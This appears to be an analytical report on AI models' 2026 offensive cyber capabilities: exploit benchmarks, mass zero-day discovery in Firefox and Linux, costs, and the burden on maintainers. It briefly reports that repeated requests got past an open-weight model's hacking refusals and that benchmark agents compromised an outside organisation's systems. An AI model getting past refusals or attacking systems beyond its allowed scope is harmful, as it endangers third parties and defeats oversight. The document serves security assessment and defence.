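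A convincing result would also need several networks designed by different people, including larger ones with cloud systems and users. Otherwise, a model's success might reflect a weak spot in one design rather than a general ability to defeat good security.

### The missing human comparison

Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, not attacking it. Some news coverage compared those five months with GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours. Neither Thesis9 nor Constantin reports a timed attempt by a human team. A good penetration-testing team might get through in an afternoon, which would make the typical AI run slow, or it might fail after a month, which would put the Astra models well ahead of that team on this network. A useful human baseline would give several teams the same goal and starting access on the range, and record how many succeeded and how long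 they took.

The cost comparison depends less on knowing how long a person would take. At the median US developer wage of $64.44 an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of $168 would pay for about two hours and 36 minutes of one person's time. AISI estimated that The Last Ones, a much weaker network, would take a person 20 hours. People would almost certainly cost more than the model, even counting the staff who set it up and supervise it. For this part of a penetration tester's work, there is already good reason to think that AI is cheaper, but the evidence that it is better than the median professional, let alone the best, is incomplete.

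### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI can restrict who uses its Astra models, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off is therefore close to how an attacker could use it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request overcame the refusals.

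In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from AISI's self-contained tasks and the seven-month figure from its ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The estimate applies only to the best open-weight model, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, finishing behind a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

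AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges, and because a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference affects how quickly open-weight models catch up, since better scaffolds might help a model that loses track but would do less for one that lacks the skill.

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Opus model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts help little if they all stall at the same place.

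Criminals can benefit from AI without using the best models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to readily available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

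If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable abilities in open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. But AISI measured the gap using open-weight models that matched closed ones from before the April 2026 jump, and it warns that the result does not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump.

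## Exploit tests, from set problems to real products

A cyber range tests a whole attack, while exploit tests focus on one part of it, turning a flaw in a program into a working exploit. Testers have repeatedly had to replace these tests as models solved them.

### Tests that models outgrew

For several years, exploit tests usually came from capture the flag, a hacking contest played on deliberately weak software. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, has 40 tasks from four such contests. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models' scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some older models' scores were lowered to correct for contamination, so the rise is overstated unless the newer scores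 are equally free of it.

CyberGym, a later benchmark, uses 1,507 known flaws in real software, but its main task is to produce a proof of concept, not an exploit. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the top score was about 20% when the benchmark came out and 83.1%, by Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Several companies now claim more than 90%.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that when Mythos Preview came out, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since retired its own capture-the-flag test as saturated, along with CVE-Bench, a test on website flaws.

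### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two harder benchmarks appeared in May 2026. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and the repair that fixed it, and has to build an exploit with V8's normal defences switched on. Automatic checks award credit for 16 separate achievements. The easiest is running the faulty code. Harder ones include gaining some control over V8's memory and then getting past the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain any damage. The hardest is running code of the agent's own choosing.

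Eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash V8, but in the standard set-up none of them ran their own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Its attempts cost $204 on average, and it made three per flaw, which works out to about $1,400 per successful exploit, including the failed attempts. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw. The comparison is imperfect because the bounty doesn't measure the hours a person would work, and the exploit has to work on the version Google is running, but the gap suggests that AI was already cheap for this work.

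The evidence on skill is more anecdotal. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, compared Mythos Preview's exploit-building to a trained specialist's. On one flaw, the model carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. The result is impressive, but it is one case picked from 41, and nobody timed specialists on the whole set.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader set of 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw, but it does not get the repair. It passes only if it runs code it should not be able to run and an AI judge agrees that it used the assigned flaw. In the first results, with a two-hour limit and the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5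 on 120.

The scores below for the two OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 41, all in V8 | 898, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
| Help given | Description and repair | Description and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Defences | On | Off by default |
| Partial credit | Yes | No |
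| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

Partial credit cannot explain Astra's two very different scores, because a perfect score on ExploitBench requires running code on all 41 tasks. The scores probably differ partly because some ExploitGym tasks have no solution. Many of ExploitGym's flaws came from fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs, and a bug that crashes a program does not necessarily let anyone take it over. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and accept that some may be impossible. ExploitBench's flaws, by contrast, come from a public tracker of V8 exploits. All the models in the first ExploitGym study together solved 239 tasks, or 27%, so Astra's 42.4% shows that many more were solvable. The highest possible score is still unknown, so Astra's result does not mean that it fails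 at 58% of what an expert could do.

The scoring rules also differ. For ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and counted the best results, whereas the original ExploitGym study allowed one. ExploitGym's judge also rejects exploits that use a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 ran forbidden code on 210 tasks but officially scored only 120, often because it found a more useful flaw nearby. A real attacker would do the same, so the strict rule understates how often an agent can get in, though it suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is.

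However, ExploitGym normally turns the defences off, which makes its tasks easier. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These ordinary protections stopped most of the exploits, though both models are now several months old.

OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and kept it offline throughout. This precaution followed an earlier incident, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in which agents running ExploitGym compromised an outside organisation's systems.

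### Checking for memorised answers

Every flaw in ExploitBench and ExploitGym is public, so models may have seen them in training. Lee and Brumley made copying harder by changing the layout of V8's memory between rounds, which breaks any exploit that relies on a fixed address. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. They saw models recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but did not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

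Changing the memory layout does not stop a model from remembering a different flaw. OpenAI found that in one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another known V8 flaw and used it to run its own code. ExploitGym's judge should have rejected this. Mythos Preview had carried out the plan that human experts had dismissed on the same flaw that Astra failed to exploit. A perfect score therefore does not mean that Astra can exploit all 41 flaws, or that it is better than Mythos Preview on every one.

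To check how much contamination mattered, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI notes that a limit on the number of steps lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. With the higher score for Sol, Astra's advantage is closer to threefold than sevenfold.

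The fall from 100% to 39% suggests memorisation, but some of it must have other causes. The new test also requires exploits against official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not allow a complete exploit. The scoring appears to differ too. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score cannot be a count of flaws exploited at least once, and it may be an average over several attempts. If a model had a 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on each independent attempt, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. The real figure would be lower, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, but the example shows how much a scoring rule can change the result.

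OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on 19 privately written programs that should not be in any training data. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Contamination probably inflated Astra's ExploitBench score, but it does not explain most of the improvement from Sol to Astra. While working on the 20 recent flaws, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have memorised from public reports.

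### FrontierCyber's real targets

Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym requires a model to find a new flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that instead uses real products, including phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each challenge specifies the product, the goal and the starting position, and the model chooses its method. It might have to copy a private file from a phone, starting from an app with no special permissions, or build a web page that takes over the browser displaying it. As in AISI's tasks, the model proves success by retrieving a flag.

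Most challenges that use current products require a zero-day. Irregular separately labels those that use older versions with known flaws. It also checks for partial progress. In some phone challenges, for example, it installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should only have access to the browser, the model has probably found a way past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal.

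Results from tests on real products are hard to compare over time. Once a product's maker discloses a flaw, finding it no longer counts as a discovery, and once the maker fixes it, models can no longer use it to attack the product. Irregular therefore compares models only when it runs them at about the same time on the same snapshot, a dated version of the whole test.

On one such snapshot, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included an exploit that ran commands on servers using a popular database, and a way for a phone app to alter text messages it only had permission to read. Another exploit took control of a common browser's engine, though with the browser's outer sandbox switched off.

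| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigns these grades before any model tries the challenges. It considers the programming language, how closely people have already examined the code, the attacker's initial access, the strength of the defences and the number of steps an attack is likely to need. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, though it should have fallen if the grades captured what is hard for a machine.

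The rise is probably noise. If the 219 challenges below Elite were split evenly among the three grades, three percentage points would amount to about two challenges. The absence of any fall is harder to dismiss. Astra did much better on the Easy challenges than on the rest, so the grades are not meaningless, but it too did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that the prediction for any single challenge can be wrong and recommends looking at the whole set, but the problem appears in the whole set.

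Human judgement may be a poor guide to which challenges are hard for models. A large, unfamiliar program is much harder for a person to read than for a model, and in AISI's earlier hacking tasks, human completion time was a weak guide to where the newest models fail. Astra's improvement over Sol is not in doubt, because the number of solved challenges does not depend on the grades. But solving 39% of the Hard challenges does not place Astra at any particular level of human skill. Timing professionals on a sample of challenges from each grade would at least show whether the grades are right for people.

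The Elite result comes from only seven challenges. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all seven about 8% of the time, so Astra's score of zero does not rule out some ability at this level. OpenAI's own experts got a better result from Astra against a hardened browser. They gave it internet access, the source code and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took control of the browser and escaped its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular's conclusion that Astra could not beat fully hardened targets may depend partly on how much time and help the model had.

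### Long attacks and staying hidden

Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a private set of ten attack scenarios in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes over many stages. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while Sol solved six. Astra was still unreliable on long attacks, often failing scenarios it had solved on other attempts.

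The network-attack and evasion scores given earlier come from Irregular's small, self-contained tasks, which it calls Atomic Challenges. A third skill, finding and exploiting flaws, makes the contrast sharper:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6.2 Astra never failed a task in the first two sets, so they could not show any further improvement. Its evasion score had plenty of room to improve but barely changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. There are too few tasks to measure a small gain, but a jump like the one on FrontierCyber would have been obvious.

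Irregular's results don't explain the difference. The reason may be that training rewards models for reaching a goal, which a program can easily check, but seldom penalises them for being noticed on the way. If so, models could quickly get better at evading detection once developers, or people adapting open-weight models, started training them for it.

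## Previously unknown flaws found in real software

Outside benchmarks such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, researchers and software makers have also used models to look for zero-days in widely used software. A model cannot have memorised these flaws, though like a human researcher, it might recall a similar mistake in another program.

### Single finds in 2025 and early 2026

In 2025, a single zero-day found with a language model was still worth its own article. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan described using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no scaffold or tools, so it could only read the code Heelan supplied and could not run anything to test whether a suspected flaw was real. Heelan also used another flaw in the same code as a benchmark, because finding it required working out how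 a login session could reach a state that the programmers had assumed was impossible.

By early 2026, AI models were finding flaws several at a time. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told a security conference that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit remotely. One of them was 23 years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini on this type of flaw: "I have never found one of these in my life before." Such direct comparisons between a model and a named expert are rare, but this one is informal because it doesn't include how long Carlini had spent looking.

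A flaw's age alone does not show how hard it was to find. A mistake can survive for 23 years because it is very subtle, or because hardly anyone has read that file since.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cost of a search

In April 2026 Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown flaws at once. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its ideas, and produced either a report with a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing.

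The researchers gave each of hundreds of copies of the model a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. They started with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first instruction.

The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Their thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total, and anyone looking for that flaw should have expected to pay roughly that much. The runs also produced several dozen other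 findings, most of them less serious. If there were 40 findings in all, they cost about $500 each.

Searching the video software FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The search turned up a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues do not consider critical and think would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a third product but failed to build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product because the flaw had not yet been fixed.

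The clearest evidence of progress comes from a test that Anthropic repeats on the same targets with each model. Each model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points across roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next.

| Model | Crashes at grades 1 and 2 | Higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | About 250 to 275 each | One at grade 3 each |
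| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful at grades 3 and 4, ten at grade 5 |

The number of minor crashes slightly more than doubled, while the number of complete takeovers rose from zero to ten. The same pattern appeared when Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Most of the improvement in this generation was therefore in exploiting flaws, which a count of flaws found would not measure.

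These tools also came to require less skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

The claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities is harder to assess. It relies on the model's own severity ratings, which Anthropic checked by hiring security professionals to review 198 reports. They gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The agreement is good, but Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not resemble the thousands that nobody had reviewed. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the reviewers could see the model's rating before choosing their own.

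Fewer than 1% of the flaws had a complete fix when Anthropic published, so it could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on each flaw, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had the report in April but doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

### Mozilla's count of Firefox fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is in a better position to count, because it has to confirm and repair what the models find. It worked with Anthropic on the project, so it isn't a fully independent witness, but it publishes its fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April fixes came from several sources:

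| Source | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzers | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI found at least four-fifths of the flaws fixed in April. Even without those, the month would have had nearly 80 fixes, about three times the usual monthly number in 2025. Some of the outside researchers who reported flaws were probably using AI too.

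*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla announcement that Firefox 148, released earlier in the year, fixed 22 security flaws found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits the increase from 22 to 271 to both better models and a system it built between the two searches, which ran many agents in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the results to the right engineers. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. In previous years, Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code, but gave up on using them widely because they raised too many false alarms. Those models only read the code, while the newer agents could also write and run test cases, which let them discard their own bad guesses.

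Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla rated none critical because it reserves that label for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using.

Mozilla usually assigns a high rating based on the type of memory error, without checking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, so the rating does not mean that anyone has an exploit. Most of these flaws could not compromise Firefox on their own, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence in turn. According to Mozilla's logs, the models also tried many times to escape the sandbox by one particular route, but a design change that Mozilla had made earlier blocked every attempt. The 271 flaws are real defects that deserved repair, but far fewer would let an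 attacker take over the browser.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run of an automated system on the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 flaws and drafted a repair for each. All 948 allow local privilege escalation, meaning that someone who can already run an ordinary program on a machine can gain complete control of it (root access). Such a flaw does not let a stranger break in over the internet, but it is valuable to an intruder who already has limited access, or to a customer on a shared server.

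The run took about 30 hours, according to Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*. Accounts of the model differ. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes it as unreleased, while OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. The work went through five stages, most of which Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, sets out in plain terms:

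1. Scout agents chose the parts of the kernel most worth examining. OpenNET reports that they narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code.
2. Analyst agents read those lines and flagged anything suspicious.
3. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software.
4. Exploit agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into working exploits, with the kernel's usual defences switched on.
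5. The system drafted repairs for people to review.

The whole run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's standard prices. The cost per flaw depends heavily on which stage one counts:

| What remained | Flaws | Share of the previous row | Whole cost divided by this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
| Working root exploit | 948 | 55% | $1,280 |
| Root exploit that also worked in Google's hardened set-up | 21 | 2% | About $58,000 |

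Language models can write a plausible report of a flaw whether or not the flaw exists, and a maintainer may need hours to find the mistake. To reproduce a flaw, the system has to make the program misbehave on a real copy of the kernel, in a test that anyone can repeat. The reproduction step removed 584 of the 2,308 candidates. Some of those could be genuine flaws that the agents failed to trigger, but without this step the maintainers might have received all 584 as unconfirmed reports.

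A working exploit is even stronger evidence, because it shows that the flaw matters. But the 776 reproduced flaws that yielded no root exploit are not necessarily harmless. OpenNET reports that OpenAI's system also built exploits for 291 flaws that leak information the user shouldn't see, and a better exploit builder might get root access from some of the rest.

The last row of the table comes from kernelCTF, a Google contest in which people attack a hardened version of Linux that leaves much less for an attacker to exploit. Ordinary hardening stopped all but 21 of the 948 root exploits. Yet by OpenNET's count, contestants had demonstrated only 26 root exploits there in all of 2026, so one 30-hour run produced nearly as many as the contest had received in about ten months.

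That is the closest thing to a human baseline for this run, but it is a loose one, because some contestants probably used AI themselves and the contest includes only researchers who want to enter. Even so, few human teams could plausibly match 21 in 30 hours. The comparison is weaker evidence of the quality of the best single exploit.

### What the bounty comparison shows

Amprazis reports that the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million in bounty programmes. That range is 948 times the prize for one such exploit at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, which is $20,000 to $70,000 according to OpenNET. Those prizes are 16 to 55 times OpenAI's cost per exploit.

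Nobody would pay $66.3 million. Contest organisers budget for a small number of winners, and the prizes are high because such exploits have been scarce. If hundreds were submitted at once, the price would collapse. Like Google's bounty for V8 exploits, a contest prize also doesn't measure how many hours a person would work.

At the median US developer wage of $64.44 an hour, the $1,280 cost of each exploit would pay for about 20 hours of work. Finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel and building a reliable exploit for it in that time would probably be fast even for a specialist, who would also earn more than the median developer. The $1,280 excludes the cost of building the system, any earlier failed runs, and reviewing the results. If those costs doubled the total, each exploit would still cost only about 40 hours' pay.

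The advantage shrinks or disappears for hardened targets. If the cost of the entire run is divided among the 21 exploits that worked in Google's set-up, each cost about $58,000, well within the range of the contest prizes. This overstates their cost, since OpenAI wasn't aiming only at that set-up and the run also produced 927 other exploits. A search directed at the hardened version might be much cheaper. Still, the low price per exploit applies to ordinary Linux systems, not well-protected ones.

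### What the rising counts mean

The number of CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has risen steeply for the Linux kernel. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, published a graph of the increase ahead of a developers' conference in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* puts the latest total at almost 2,000 for a single release.

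The kernel project gives a CVE to almost any fixed bug that could conceivably affect security, so the 2,000 flaws are not all dangerous. They include some that give an attacker root access and others that might crash an unusual machine. The trend is more informative than the total, but it mostly reflects how many flaws people looked for, found and fixed. The count rises when models improve, and also when more people run the same model.

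Severity ratings only partly solve this problem. Two-thirds of the 271 Firefox flaws were rated high severity, which suggests that Mythos Preview's findings were not mostly trivial. But Mozilla rates flaws by the type of error, Anthropic relies mostly on the model's own judgement, and OpenAI counted only flaws with a working exploit, so it would make little sense to add the three companies' totals together or draw a growth curve through them. OpenAI's *patch the planet* also reports that engineers in one of the company's own programmes had to build a tool to correct the severity ratings of reported flaws.

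According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks real attacks, attackers use about 1% of the flaws that become public. If that held for OpenAI's 948 flaws, attackers would use nine or ten of them. But the percentage comes from a period when building an exploit took scarce human skill, so attackers had reason to concentrate on the few flaws worth the effort. At $1,280 per exploit, or less as prices fall, they could afford to use more. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that most of these flaws have not hurt anyone so far, but weaker evidence about how many attackers will use in the next few years.

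The counts also combine flaws that have been in the software for years with newly introduced ones. The first thorough search of a twenty-year-old program finds two decades of mistakes, leaving only those it missed for the next search. A fall in the monthly count could therefore mean that the software has become safer, even while the models continue to improve. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still directs its development, suggested in November that the worst of the surge in AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

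That may prove premature. OpenAI had announced the 948 flaws only days earlier, and by Amprazis's count the maintainers had fixed just 61. The search had also skipped 93% of the kernel's code, although the agents considered that code less promising.

A smaller project suggests that each stronger AI system can find flaws that earlier ones missed. The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for reverse engineering, had spent years checking the code with fuzzers and other automatic tools, and early in 2026 had fixed everything that an OpenAI system found. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner, which uses Mythos, delivered 372 more reports. The maintainer, who writes as pancake, tested them and found no false positives (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). Pancake acknowledges that the scanner and the instructions it received may explain part of the difference, so the 372 reports cannot all be attributed to a better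 model.

### False reports, true reports and the people who fix them

Somebody has to read each report, decide whether it is right, write a fix and test it. In open-source projects, that person is often a volunteer. This burden changed within a few months for curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices.

The problem at first was false vulnerability reports. In January 2026 curl received seven reports in sixteen hours through its bug-bounty programme, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and working through them took the team a good while. LWN lists several remedies that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had already tried. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers they stopped admitting it.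 Stenberg also tried public shaming, which worked a little, and banned offenders, but they could open new accounts.

People were sending in whatever a model produced because they had nothing to lose and one report in many might earn a reward. The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January to remove that incentive. Stenberg still thought AI could be useful. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI help.

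From about March the reports became much better, and there were still a great many of them. Curl also gained access to Mythos Preview's findings through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early use of the model. Tsai quotes Stenberg as saying that, of five supposed vulnerabilities, one was real, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

One vulnerability in curl is a modest result beside the 271 in Firefox, but curl is a far smaller program. The three false positives are more instructive, because Anthropic reports none in FFmpeg, where an automatic tool detects illegal uses of memory and a crash is clear evidence of a flaw. The curl team rejected its three because the manual already documented the behaviour. Whether such behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what users have been promised, which running the program cannot settle. Reproducing reported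 flaws eliminates invented ones, but a person still has to resolve this kind of disagreement.

Accurate reports can overwhelm a project too. Radare2 has over a million lines of code and one maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. Its policy is to disclose and fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours. If each of the 372 reports took one hour to check, fix and test, they would take more than nine weeks of full-time work. Mozilla could handle its large number of reports because it had staff, and even then more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

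Linux has far more developers than radare2, but it relies on a limited number of experienced reviewers. Tom's Hardware quotes its maintainers describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed". The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people not to report a flaw unless they are available to explain it, discuss it and run further tests, and warns that the team may abandon a report if its author can't. An AI user who doesn't understand the finding will struggle to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up duties on the kernel's memory-management code because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches.

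AI can also take over some of the repair work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, AI-driven fixes made up much of one recent Linux kernel version, and in one part of the kernel AI-written fixes outnumbered the bug reports. If this spreads, maintainers will spend less time writing fixes and more time deciding whether to trust them.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a variety of conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and broke nothing else. Both models rarely succeeded. They often blocked one way to exploit a flaw but left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six cases were chosen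 to be difficult, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary flaws, and stronger models have been released since. Still, the results show why OpenAI's 948 draft patches can't be counted as 948 fixes, although Leong's article describes the flaws as "found and fixed".

A fix protects only the machines that install it, so more frequent fixes also give attackers more N-days to work on. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, responded in September by moving its regular updates to a two-week cycle. An attacker who can build an exploit overnight would still have most of those two weeks to use it.

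## AI compared directly with fuzzers and professional testers

The searches of Firefox and the Linux kernel showed that AI can find many flaws, but not how many of them another method would have found. Measuring that requires testing another method on the same target over the same period. Google has compared an AI system with a fuzzer in this way, academic researchers have compared agents with penetration testers, and contest organisers have let AI teams compete against human teams. AI often did about as well as strong competitors, though the result sometimes depended on the scoring.

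### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on Chrome's V8 engine

Google runs two automatic bug finders on V8, Chrome's engine for web-page code: Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for such engines, and Big Sleep, an AI agent. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two tools' reports from April to September 2026 for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers.

Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added code and send their reports through the same system to the same bug tracker, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on new code within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

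The winner depends on what counts as a find:

| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's lead in total reports is partly due to configuration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings, which were real bugs but mattered little for security. Duplicates inflate Fuzzilli's lead in labelled vulnerabilities, because the reporting system can count two slightly different crashes from one flaw as two flaws. The system filed one Fuzzilli report in May and closed it the same day, before any developer had touched it, probably because the fix for another report had fixed both.

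The count of fixes excludes duplicates and intended behaviour. It is the most useful of the three because a developer thought each flaw worth fixing. Groß calls 45 against 37 roughly a tie. If each of the 82 finds had been equally likely to come from either tool, a gap of eight or more would appear by chance about 44% of the time.

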